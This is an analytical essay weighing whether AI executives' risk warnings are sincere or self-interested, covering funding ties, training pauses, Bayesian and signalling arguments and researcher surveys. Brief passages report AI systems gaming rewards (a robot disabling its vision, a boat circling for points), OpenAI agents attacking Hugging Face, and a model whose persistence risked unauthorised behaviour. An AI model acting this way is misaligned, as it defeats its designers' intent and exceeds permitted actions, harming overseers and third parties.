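Jacob Coxon's resignation post spread so fast that people wondered whether he had professional help. On 24 September 2026, Pirate Wires' *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar* reported that DEY., a public-relations firm, had been booking his interviews. One source added that the firm had arranged interviews in advance for Nate Soares, another prominent AI safety advocate, to coincide with Coxon's announcement.

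Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'* reports that the reporters had two sources and an email in which DEY. tried to book Coxon for 9 September, the day after he resigned. Coxon had answered "Not at all" when Bret Baier of Fox News asked whether he had worked with third parties on his campaign. Neither Coxon nor the firm immediately responded to Pirate Wires. If the report is accurate, his answer was misleading, and people have reason to be more careful with what he says about his campaign.

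It is still unclear who, if anyone, paid the firm. DEY.'s clients have included Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks AI is likely to kill everyone, and Timnit Gebru, who thinks such warnings distract from real harm, so the client list isn't evidence of a single sponsor. Nothing in the report suggests that Anthropic was involved. Whistleblowers often need help with the press, and Coxon could have accepted it openly without weakening his argument.

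### What the companies pay for

Two groups that side with opponents of strict regulation also don't disclose their donors, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*. Build American AI promotes the kind of federal framework that OpenAI and a16z prefer, and Innovation Council Action supports the Trump administration's approach.

Some think tanks get part of their funding from the companies whose regulation they discuss. Google's published list of organisations it supports has included the R Street Institute and the Competitive Enterprise Institute, both of which generally favour light regulation. Free-market think tanks held that view long before anyone proposed an AI law, so Google may have funded groups that already agreed with it.

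Universities take the companies' money too. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla examined computer science professors at four leading universities. More than half of those whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies. An expert with no connection to the industry would therefore be hard to find, but the result doesn't show how the money affects professors' views on regulation. A professor with a Google grant might favour strict rules, light ones or none.

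The OpenAI Foundation, which owns 26% of OpenAI, is also becoming a major donor. It plans to spend at least $1 billion in 2026, partly on AI safety. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, the foundation's closeness to the company alarms many nonprofit leaders. A safety group that took the foundation's money would depend on OpenAI's success at least as directly as Redwood depends on Anthropic's. The Next Web says that if AI shares collapsed, the budget for checking AI companies would shrink when those checks were most needed.

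### Does the money change what anyone says?

A donor can shift a debate without changing anyone's mind. Suppose ten groups study AI on $1 million each, and five of them fear a catastrophe. A donor who shares that fear gives those five another $9 million each. They now have $50 million of the field's $55 million and can hire most of the field's staff, although every group still says what it said before. Legislators who hear mainly from the richer groups may overestimate how much experts agree.

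Comparing what groups said before their first grant with what rejected applicants said could show whether donors select people who already agree with them. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". That is possible, but Coefficient might have refused because it thinks a pause is a bad idea or her group is ineffective. Her explanation would be more convincing if Coefficient turned down other groups whose proposals would cost Anthropic money, including groups whose methods Coefficient admired.

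Evidence that money changes what people say would include a group softening its position after a grant, excusing in Anthropic what it condemned in OpenAI, or suppressing a report. The best-known case of this kind involves Google and the think tank New America, which had received millions of dollars from the company and its chairman, Eric Schmidt. In 2017 New America parted with a team of antitrust researchers after their leader praised a European fine against Google. The New York Times reported that Schmidt had expressed his displeasure. New America denied that Google was the reason, so the cause is disputed even in this case.

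Groups and outlets with ties to Anthropic's investors have criticised the company. In *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*, Transformer revealed that Anthropic's gift to Public First Action could not be spent on elections. Anthropic had not disclosed this restriction, even though many news outlets assumed the money would pay for campaign advertisements. Transformer also criticised Public First Action, which wants AI companies to be more transparent, for passing at least $5.5 million from anonymous donors to super PACs. It has also questioned whether Anthropic's employees should finance the groups that judge their employer. Transformer probably would not have published these stories if it existed to protect Anthropic.

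But criticism of this kind doesn't challenge the donors' belief that AI is dangerous. A better test of a group's independence would be whether it could publicly conclude that the danger was small and keep its grant.

Researchers could measure the effect of money more systematically by comparing applicants that narrowly won a grant with applicants that narrowly missed one. If both sets had said similar things about Anthropic beforehand, but the winners criticized it less harshly afterwards, the grants would be the likely reason. The funders would first have to disclose which applicants they rejected and how close each came to winning.

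## Do the executives who give the warnings believe them?

Sam Altman and Elon Musk called AI a threat to humanity before either had an AI company to promote. In August 2014 Musk wrote on Twitter that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes", and two months later he compared building it to "summoning the demon". In February 2015 Altman, who then ran the startup incubator Y Combinator, wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". The next month he asked governments to regulate it. Both men helped found OpenAI that December, so they can't have been advertising its products or protecting it from competitors when they gave these warnings.

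Altman and Musk evidently didn't invent their fear of AI to sell ChatGPT or Grok. But their old statements are weaker evidence of what they think now, after years of running AI companies. Altman also saw the commercial possibilities early. In June 2015 he joked at a conference that AI would probably end the world, but that there would be great companies in the meantime. He hoped that regulation would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys", and within months of saying so he was recruiting for his own AI lab.

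Dario Amodei's early writing on AI risk is milder. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which he wrote with five other researchers while at Google, describes ways AI systems might cause accidents. A cleaning robot might knock over a vase because nobody had told it to avoid breaking vases, or disable its vision because its reward depended on not seeing a mess. Amodei cites the paper in his November 2026 essay as a sign that he worried about AI's risks long before he founded Anthropic. The paper does show that he took unintended behaviour seriously when few people in the field did, but not that he expected a catastrophe. It argues that one can study such accidents without invoking extreme scenarios.

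### Emails and a diary

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI revealed private messages from the company's early years. In May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought almost certainly not, and concluded that someone other than Google should develop it first. The email matches what he was writing in public, and he had no reason to expect strangers to read it.

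But Altman had a reason to please Musk in the email. Musk was rich, and his fears about AI were well known in the field. Musk's lawyers have since argued that Altman echoed those fears to get Musk's money and the use of his name.

The messages of September 2017 are harder to explain that way, because the founders were quarrelling. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote on behalf of himself and Greg Brockman that they did not want Musk to have absolute control of the company, since he could become a dictator with AGI (AI that equals or surpasses people at most tasks). They asked Altman, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" After working with him for nearly two years, they could not tell what drove him. They suspected him of ambition but did not suggest that he thought AI was safe.

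Brockman's diary from the same period, which also came out in the case, contains the question "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" This plainly shows the financial interest that accusers allege. But in the same weeks he was arguing in private that the wrong person in charge of AGI would be a disaster. He seems to have both wanted the money and feared the technology.

### What their employees say

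If the executives were pretending, their senior staff would probably know. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". More than 1,300 had signed by September, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. Many of the signatories own shares that a slowdown could make less valuable. But signing required little of them, the letter committed nobody to action, and a person can favour such tools without expecting extinction. The signatories are a minority of the industry's staff, since Anthropic alone had about 2,500 employees in late 2025.

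Evan Hubinger took a greater risk when he put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. He said in the same post that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning a plan to make it behave as intended. Few companies would want that publicity in the weeks before a share offering. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* adds that he was giving a personal view and considers the risk from today's models low. Hubinger leads a safety team, and people who fear AI are more likely to take such jobs, so his estimate is weak evidence of what the average employee believes and no direct evidence of what Amodei believes.

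In his resignation posts, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* reproduces in Turkish, Jacob Coxon denied that the fear was a marketing trick. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers express their fears in private but choose their words carefully in the press to sound reasonable. He didn't name them, so nobody can check this. But he was accusing both of his former employers of gambling with people's lives, and someone that hostile would have had every reason to say that the bosses were faking their fear. His accusation of recklessness also makes sense only if they know about the danger.

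Coxon also gave up money by leaving Anthropic after four months, two months before his first shares would have vested, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*, which cites his interview with Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. Nobody has published the size of the grant. He still owns shares in OpenAI, so a cynic could say he was damaging its competitor, although he criticised OpenAI in the same post. He told Mills that he had not personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead, so his charge of irresponsibility rests on where he thinks the race is leading.

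When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth about $1.7 million, most of what his family owned. OpenAI later said it would not take back anyone's vested shares, but only after the press reported the policy, so he could not have counted on keeping his when he refused. Coxon and Kokotajlo have proved their own sincerity about as well as anyone can, but that doesn't show whether the people who stayed, whose sincerity is in dispute, believe their own warnings.

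### What restraint has cost the companies

In October 2026, Amodei answered a critic, Nathan Calvin of Encode, with a list of nine decisions that he said had made AI safer to Anthropic's disadvantage. Calvin had compiled a list of his own. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports one of Amodei's best examples, the delayed release of Anthropic's Mythos models. Anthropic had the models in February 2026 but kept them from general release until June while it built stronger safeguards against hacking. Until then, only selected partners working on cyber defence could use them. Amodei thought the company had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

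Anthropic's revenue more than doubled from one quarter to the next while it limited the release of Mythos. It took in more than $16 billion in the first half of the year, including more than $11.5 billion in the second quarter, according to Vesti.bg's *Президентът на Anthropic атакува OpenAI заради сделка с Пентагона*. The limited release cost Anthropic whatever further sales Mythos would have brought, but it also made people curious. Masnick (2026), a technology writer at Techdirt, thought it was either the greatest marketing hype ever or an appropriate level of caution, and more likely something in between.

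One can roughly estimate the cost of a training delay by assuming that it postpones all of the company's growth by the length of the delay. If quarterly revenue has been rising by *G* each quarter, a delay of *w* weeks reduces revenue by about *G* × *w*/13 in each later quarter, because a quarter has 13 weeks.

In August 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reported that OpenAI's revenue had grown from $5.7 billion in the first quarter to $6.7 billion in the second. For a pause of two weeks in a 13-week quarter, the formula gives $1 billion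 × 2/13, or about $150 million a quarter, roughly 2% of revenue. OpenAI also estimates that its new monitoring adds 20% to the computing used by the activity it monitors.

The same method gives a much larger figure for Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks, about $3.2 billion a quarter. Anthropic's quarterly revenue had risen by about $7 billion, and six weeks is 6/13 of a quarter. Both estimates are probably too high, since existing models also attract new customers, and a company that postpones training can sell some of the idle computing power. But even $800 million, a fourth of the Anthropic estimate, would be a lot to spend on a gesture.

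A rival explanation is that the training was late anyway. 刘 quotes internet users who suspected that "paused for safety" would become the standard excuse for a disappointing training run, and notes that outsiders can hardly tell a safety pause from a disappointing run. AI companies do miss schedules. Anthropic planned to release Opus 3.5 in 2024, and when it didn't appear, Amodei said only that it would come at some point, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline*. He didn't attribute that delay to caution, which counts slightly in his favour now.

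According to Mint's *Why is Anthropic delaying its next AI model until 2027?*, Anthropic moved the start of training from November to January and may extend the delay. It said no particular breach had prompted the decision. Amodei said Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems. That is a believable reason to wait, but it would be more convincing if the evaluators inside Anthropic confirmed that the chips, data and staff were ready in November.

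The delay also came at a convenient time for Anthropic. The company had released two new models that month, and it announced the delay 11 days after its shares began trading, by which time it no longer had to sell the offering to investors. *Страх от загуба на контрол*, a Bulgarian news report, cites a 5% rise in the shares on the day of the announcement. But Common Dreams dates the essay to Monday night, after the market had closed, so the essay may not have caused the rise.

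OpenAI's pause has a different weakness as evidence. Its agents had just attacked Hugging Face, and its tests suggested that its next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking, so even executives who thought extinction was nonsense would have had to tighten security, if only to avoid lawsuits. In September OpenAI again paused the training of its most advanced models and withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", because it had become more persistent at its tasks and OpenAI had to balance that against unauthorised behaviour. The announcement came the day before AI executives met the president. These decisions are good evidence that OpenAI fears accidents, a more modest belief than the one Altman professed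 in 2015.

Altman also cited safety when he ruled out a share offering in 2026. Globes' *כך הצליח ציוץ של חוקר בן 27 לדחות הנפקה של טריליון ד'* says OpenAI was expected to raise at least $60 billion, but that he may only have been announcing a delay he had already planned. OpenAI's $12.3 billion operating loss in the second quarter and slower growth than its investors wanted would have been reason enough to wait.

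### The quarrel with the Pentagon

In Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, the private record supports the public story. Early in 2026 the Department of War asked for the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, and the government stopped buying from it and named it a supply chain risk. Emails between Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary who handled the talks, later came out in court. The Next Web reported that they show the two sides were arguing about these limits.

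Federal contracts were a tiny part of Anthropic's revenue, so the larger risk was that military contractors would drop Claude too. In August a federal judge found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, but in September an appeals court upheld a separate designation by two votes to one, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

Michael's own explanation is that a supplier that forbids weapons development is a risk to a department whose other suppliers make weapons. One could also suspect Anthropic of courting customers and recruits who dislike the administration. OpenAI says its agreement with the Pentagon forbids mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, so Anthropic may have lost a lot of business over terms that a better negotiator could have got. Holding firm would still be a strange way to make money, since the company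 could not know in February how many customers it would lose. But the dispute was about what governments may do with AI, and an executive could hold firm on that without believing that AI might escape everyone's control.

### Promises that gave way

Both companies have also weakened their safety commitments when they became inconvenient. Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy promised to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In May 2025, about a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, the company narrowed its security standard so that it no longer had to protect the model from theft by certain employees. The third version of the policy, in early 2026, dropped the promise to slow down or stop unilaterally if Anthropic could not show that the risks were under control. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces Calvin's list, which includes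 this last change. *Two Anthropics* (Dubach, 2026) notes that the company said the replacement "can and will change".

OpenAI promised in July 2023 to spend a fifth of the computing power it had then secured on controlling superhuman AI. Less than a year later, it dissolved the team responsible. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, wrote when he left that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its safety framework that lets it relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without similar protections.

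Amodei defends Anthropic's changes as necessary for flexibility. His position has a serious argument behind it, since a company that stops alone may lose its influence without making anyone safer. But that was just as true in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise and had far less revenue to lose. The executives could still believe in the danger, but the changes show that they sometimes put staying ahead first when the two conflicted.

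Some people who share the fear have lost patience with Anthropic. The Dossier's *AI Doomers Agree on One Thing*, a hostile commentary, describes a statement published the day before the company's shares began trading. The statement's signatories, including Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, accuse Anthropic of exploiting its reputation for safety to advance its commercial and political ambitions. Charlie Bullock, who had defended parts of Anthropic's draft bill in October, wrote after Amodei's November essay that the company "has to be judged on the basis of its actions". He predicted that it would keep opposing strong safety laws, but said he would love to be wrong.

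### "If we stop, someone worse will build it"

People who hear an executive call AI deadly often ask why the executive keeps building it. The usual answer is that someone else would build it anyway. Altman gave this answer in his 2015 email, naming Google as the other developer. Amodei wrote in September that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it "in the hands of authoritarian powers". He adds that a careful company at the frontier can lead the others to take more care. He asks new recruits to tell the firms they turned down which safety practice attracted them to Anthropic, and says those firms then become much more interested in that practice.

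The answer is at least consistent with belief in the danger. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 15% without Anthropic and 12% with it. Someone who believed those figures ought to keep working there, and doing so despite the 12% risk would not be hypocritical. But if Anthropic also speeds up other companies, the risk with it might be 17%, and the same person ought to quit. Nobody can measure how much Anthropic changes the risk. Dubach points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted safety policies much like Anthropic's but might have done so anyway under pressure from regulators.

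The problem with this answer is that every developer can give it. The founders of OpenAI distrusted Google, the founders of Anthropic had left OpenAI, and Musk started xAI because he distrusted them all. Each new company was supposed to make AI safer, but the result was four companies racing each other. Coxon complained of excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China, which people use to justify pressing on regardless.

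People with no stake in an AI company also disagree about this. The blogger Scott Alexander supports a global pause but opposes urging worried employees to quit and worried companies to stop alone. Like the companies, he argues that if no pause comes, this would leave AI to be built by the people who care least about safety. Mowshowitz, in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, replies that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a "damn good reason" to continue, and that resignations obviously work. Coxon's resignation certainly got more attention than anything he could have done in four more months at work.

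### Sincere belief can still follow interest

Motivated reasoning is psychologists' term for the tendency to reach the conclusions one wants to reach. People who do it are not lying, but they look harder for reasons to support those conclusions, question favorable evidence less, and stop once their case seems respectable.

The economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein and their colleagues showed this in an experiment published in 1995. They gave pairs of students the file of a real lawsuit over a road accident, assigned one to be the plaintiff and the other the defendant, and paid them for correctly guessing what a judge would award. Despite this reward, students who learned their role before reading the file disagreed by about $18,500 on average, with guesses that favored their own side. The gap was about $7,000 when students learned their role only after reading the file.

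By that standard, the executives' belief that AI is dangerous is fairly trustworthy, because Altman and Musk held it before they had AI companies to defend. Their belief that their own company should build AI deserves more suspicion, because they formed it while founding or running that company.

Anthropic would benefit most from believing that AI is very dangerous in careless hands and quite safe in careful ones. Amodei's November essay comes close to this when it says that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz remarks that Amodei has to take this position because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy. The position may still be true. Amodei evidently knows about the financial pressure, since he called the money at stake a "trap" in a January 2026 essay, according to Quartz. In *Anthropic are the Good Guys* (2026), a sympathetic account, former employee Vendrov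 says that a "fear-greed complex" paralysed him at the company three years earlier and has since spread through the whole San Francisco Bay Area.

Amodei also promises that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed it could build AI safely. Mowshowitz finds no explanation of why Amodei would notice in time, or why he would then stop. Someone who expects to be tempted to continue can decide in advance which test results would mean stopping, and let outsiders judge whether those results have occurred. Anthropic's 2023 policy did the first, but the company rewrote it when it had much more to lose by stopping.

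## Does a financial motive discredit a warning?

If a critic proved that Dario Amodei gets richer every time he warns about AI, that would not change how dangerous AI is, because what the systems can do does not depend on who owns shares in Anthropic. But most people can't examine the systems themselves, so they have to decide how far to believe him, and his financial interest could reasonably affect that decision.

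### Arguments against the speaker

"Amodei sells AI, so AI isn't dangerous" is a circumstantial ad hominem, which means rejecting a claim because of the speaker's interests instead of addressing the speaker's reasons. The conclusion doesn't follow, since a true warning can also be profitable.

Douglas Walton, a Canadian philosopher who wrote widely on such arguments, used the term more narrowly, for the charge that people's conduct contradicts their words. In his standard example, a parent who smokes tells a child not to, and the child answers, "But you smoke." The child may have reason to doubt the parent's sincerity, but smoking is still harmful. People make the same reply to executives who call AI deadly and keep building it. Walton classed appeals to someone's financial interest separately, as bias ad hominem arguments. He thought both kinds of argument could reasonably raise doubts about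 how far to rely on a person's word, but that it was a mistake to treat those doubts as a refutation.

The genetic fallacy is the related mistake of judging a belief by where it came from. August Kekulé, a nineteenth-century chemist, said the ring structure of benzene came to him in a dream of a snake seizing its own tail. A dream is poor evidence for a chemical structure, but chemists accept the ring because experiments support it. When Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres trace the fear of extinction to an ideology, they may explain why some people adopted the idea, but they would need a different argument to show that it is wrong.

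Anthropic's defenders can make the opposite mistake of treating a fallacy in David Sacks's accusation as evidence that the warning is true. If his accusation is a fallacy, that only removes one reason to doubt the warning.

An accuser can also leave the accused no way to answer. In 1864 the Catholic priest John Henry Newman, whose honesty a critic had attacked in print, called this "poisoning the wells", because readers would take anything he said in his defence for another lie. Treating an AI company's warnings as marketing and its silence as concealment does the same thing. Sacks's challenge to the companies to slow down voluntarily at least gave them a way to answer.

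### Trust and evidence

A speaker's financial interest matters most when people have to take a claim on trust. If a company says that an unreleased model frightened its staff, outsiders have only its word, so it is fair to ask what the company gains. That question is irrelevant when Jack Clark describes a program that drove a boat in circles to collect points, because other researchers can train a similar program and see what it does.

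Yann LeCun questioned the evidence in Anthropic's cyberattack report and accused the company of wanting to frighten people. Releasing more data could have answered only the first criticism.

Checkable evidence can still mislead if a company with a financial stake chooses which results to publish. Suppose a company runs 20 independent tests on a harmless model, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one alarming result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The company could publish only that result without saying anything false. A company that wanted to reassure people could publish only the reassuring results. Critics who know a company's motive therefore know to ask for the full set of results.

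People don't always notice whether an argument relies on the speaker's authority. *Toward an experimental account of argumentation*, a review of research on how people judge arguments, describes two experiments in which participants read short dialogues and rated how reasonable the second speaker's reply was. Personal attacks seemed less unreasonable to them when the attacks looked like a challenge to the first speaker's authority, even if the first speaker had never relied on it. An attack on Amodei's motives may therefore sound fair even when he has offered evidence.

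### How much weight a warning loses

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability given new evidence, shows how much a motive should matter. Let *p* be the probability that a danger is real before anyone speaks, *a* the chance the speaker would warn if it is real, and *f* the chance the speaker would warn if it is not. After a warning, the probability that the danger is real is *pa* ÷ (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

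In an example with invented numbers, 300 of 1,000 possible dangers are real, and two speakers each warn of 90% of the real ones, giving 270 true warnings each. The first speaker is disinterested and also warns of 10% of the 700 unreal dangers, which adds 70 false warnings. Of this speaker's 340 warnings, 270 are true, so hearing one should raise belief that the danger is real from 30% to about 79%. The second speaker profits from alarm and might warn of 60% of the unreal dangers. That adds 420 false warnings, so 270 of 690 are true and hearing one should raise belief only to about 39%.

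If a speaker warns just as often whether or not the danger is real, the warning gives listeners no information, and someone who thought the danger 30% likely should still think so after hearing it. A financial motive can therefore make a warning worthless as evidence, but it cannot turn the warning into evidence of safety. The warning would be evidence of safety only if the speaker warned more often when there was no danger than when there was, and a financial motive is unlikely to produce that pattern.

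The same calculation applies to people who profit when the public is not worried about AI. Suppose they offer reassurance 90% of the time when there is no danger, and the more they stand to gain, the more often they offer it when there is danger.

| Invented case | Chance of the statement if the danger is real | Chance if it is not | Belief in the danger afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning, disinterested speaker | 90% | 10% | 79% |
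| Warning, interested speaker | 90% | 60% | 39% |
| Warning, whatever the facts | 90% | 90% | 30% |
| Reassurance, disinterested speaker | 10% | 90% | 5% |
| Reassurance, interested speaker | 60% | 90% | 22% |
| Reassurance, whatever the facts | 90% | 90% | 30% |

Anyone who discounts Amodei's warnings as self-interested should therefore discount Jensen Huang's reassurance too. A listener who ignores both men returns to 30%, not to zero. In practice, people start from very different values of *p*, which is one reason the same accusation persuades some of them that the danger is imaginary and leaves others as worried as before.

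Nobody has measured how often any AI executive would raise a false alarm (*f*). Critics who call the warnings a sales pitch are in effect saying that *f* is high. Even the warnings that Sam Altman and Elon Musk gave before they had AI companies don't show how often the two men would raise a false alarm today.

### Cheap talk

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and the listener cannot verify it. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much a listener can learn from such a statement when the speaker and listener want slightly different things.

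Their model applies easily to a warning. An adviser knows how serious a danger is on a scale from 0 to 1, where every level is equally likely. The listener wants to take exactly as much caution as the danger deserves, but the adviser always wants 0.1 more. The listener can't trust exact figures from the adviser, because an adviser who expected to be believed would add 0.1 to each one.

A vaguer message can still be honest. In the most informative outcome, the adviser says "low" if the danger is below 0.3 and "high" if it is above. The listener responds with a level of caution at the middle of the reported range, either 0.15 or 0.65. Suppose the true danger is 0.25. The adviser would like caution of 0.35, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so the adviser truthfully says "low". As the gap between what the two sides want grows, the listener learns less from the messages, and once the gap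 reaches 0.25 the listener learns nothing.

In this model, "high" could mean anything from 0.3 to 1, while "low" means between 0 and 0.3. A warning from someone who profits from alarm is therefore vague, while reassurance from the same person is quite precise. This is why statements against the speaker's own interest count for more. American courts usually exclude second-hand testimony, but they make an exception when the original speaker is unavailable and the statement was so damaging to that person's finances that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it.

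Bayes' theorem gives the same result. A speaker who would lose money by warning might therefore warn about only half of the real dangers and 2% of the unreal ones. If 300 of 1,000 possible dangers are real, this speaker gives 150 true warnings and 14 false ones, so a warning should raise a listener's belief that the danger is real from 30% to about 91%. By the same reasoning, Huang's remark that the pessimists say "a lot of very sensible things" deserves more attention than his complaint that people are panicking.

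### Costly signals

Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) explains how someone can prove a claim that anyone could make. Every job applicant claims to be capable. If capable people find studying easier, a degree can show who is telling the truth even if it teaches nothing useful, because less capable people would find it too hard to be worth the higher wage.

An AI company can show in a similar way that it believes its own warning. Suppose, with invented numbers, that delaying a model would earn a company $500 million in goodwill but cost it $800 million in sales. A company that thinks the danger is imaginary would expect to lose $300 million by delaying, so it wouldn't delay. A company that also expects the delay to prevent $400 million in accidents would expect to gain $100 million. The delay is a costly signal because only a company that believes its warning would choose it.

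If a delay in training cost $300 million, a sincere company and an insincere one would both profit from it, so delaying would not show that a company was sincere. Neither would delay at a cost of $1 billion, so a company that refuses to stop may still be sincere. When Anthropic and OpenAI postponed training in 2026, outsiders could roughly estimate the lost revenue but not the value of the goodwill gained, and they need both figures to know how strongly the delays indicated sincerity.

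Even a perfect signal shows only what the company believes, and the company could be wrong. In the example, the signal shows that the company expects accidents costing hundreds of millions of dollars, but not that it expects extinction.

### Does a company lose by warning about its own product?

A manufacturer that calls its product dangerous ordinarily speaks against its own interest, but AI companies have several audiences, and a warning that alarms one can please another. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (March 2026) calls the warnings effective for fundraising but "a scary pitch to consumers". It cites an NBC News poll in which only 26% of voters viewed AI positively. Several chief executives privately told Axios they were nervous that hostility to AI could grow into a movement to ban it before the 2028 election.

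Steve Dowling, a former technology executive, thought the warnings were partly fundraising, partly a way for the executives to justify their existence, and probably a little ego. Paul Keary, who runs the consultancy Teneo, told Axios that some executives say their concern is genuine. An executive could be genuinely concerned and also have the motives Dowling described.

The subject of a warning also affects how far a financial motive discredits it. A car maker that calls all cars deadly and says it has the best brakes is advertising, but it would be speaking against its interest if it announced a fault in those brakes. Amodei's argument that careful companies must stay ahead of careless ones resembles the advertisement, because it gives investors a reason to back Anthropic. Evan Hubinger's admission that the company had no plan yet for controlling superintelligence is closer to announcing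 a fault. The warnings in Anthropic's prospectus are somewhere in between, because they describe faults in its own models but securities law gave the company a reason to disclose them.

There is no general rule for whether an AI company's warning is for or against its interest. It depends on who was meant to hear the warning and whose product it would put people off buying. When that is unclear, it is sensible to give the warning some weight and see whether people with less to gain agree.

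### Do independent researchers agree?

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are the best-known scientists who give similar warnings but don't run an AI company. Hinton puts the chance of human extinction from loss of control at 50%, according to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that Bengio said in 2023 that he saw a 20% probability that AI "turns out catastrophic". The same paper quotes Amodei's range of 10–25% for something going "really quite catastrophically wrong". Bengio's estimate is within Amodei's range, and Hinton's is well above it.

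Neither Hinton nor Bengio is perfectly disinterested. Bengio now leads LawZero, a non-profit that raises money to build safer AI, and both men have reputations to protect. But they have much less to gain than Amodei does from a law that shuts out Anthropic's competitors. The views of two famous scientists are still poor evidence of what scientists in general think. LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio, thinks their warnings are wrong.

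Surveys avoid that problem but have others. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. Among the 1,321 who answered a question about the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large numbers. An earlier version of the paper (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

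Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, read the questions in AI Impacts' survey and declined to take part. He objected that such questions themselves promote the idea that AI threatens human existence, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Others have suspected that worried researchers were more likely to reply, or that AI Impacts wanted to please its funders.

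Here, outsiders can examine the evidence instead of the motive. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says that about 15% of the roughly 20,000 researchers it contacted took the survey. The invitation didn't mention risk, and 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people can have quit because extinction came up. Respondents who had thought little or not at all about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. That is a good answer to the suspicion that worried people produced the result, but a weaker one to Dietterich, because someone who has never thought about a subject may write 5% just to avoid writing zero.

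A larger survey seems at first to contradict this one. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed responses from 4,260 AI researchers surveyed in June and July 2024. Of those who answered the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only 3% named existential risk. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by misuse and misinformation. In answer to a separate question, 87% said that AI's benefits outweighed or equalled its risks.

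The two results are compatible. A homeowner can put the chance of a serious fire at 5% and still worry most about the mortgage. The 3% also leaves out another 4% of answers, which the researchers classified under "alignment and control", meaning whether AI will do what people want. O'Donovan and colleagues' response rate was low. They report 7.6%, which counts every survey someone started, but the surveys they analysed came from about 4% of the 99,516 people invited.

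Both surveys are now old, yet *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) still used the 2023 figures as its human benchmark in November 2026. A newer survey by the news site Cybernews reached just 103 researchers in October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30.4% of them thought it very plausible that AI able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33.3% thought it somewhat plausible. Nearly half still expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which appears to describe the same survey, reports that more than half favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. With so few respondents, each percentage could be off by about nine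 points, even if they were a random sample.

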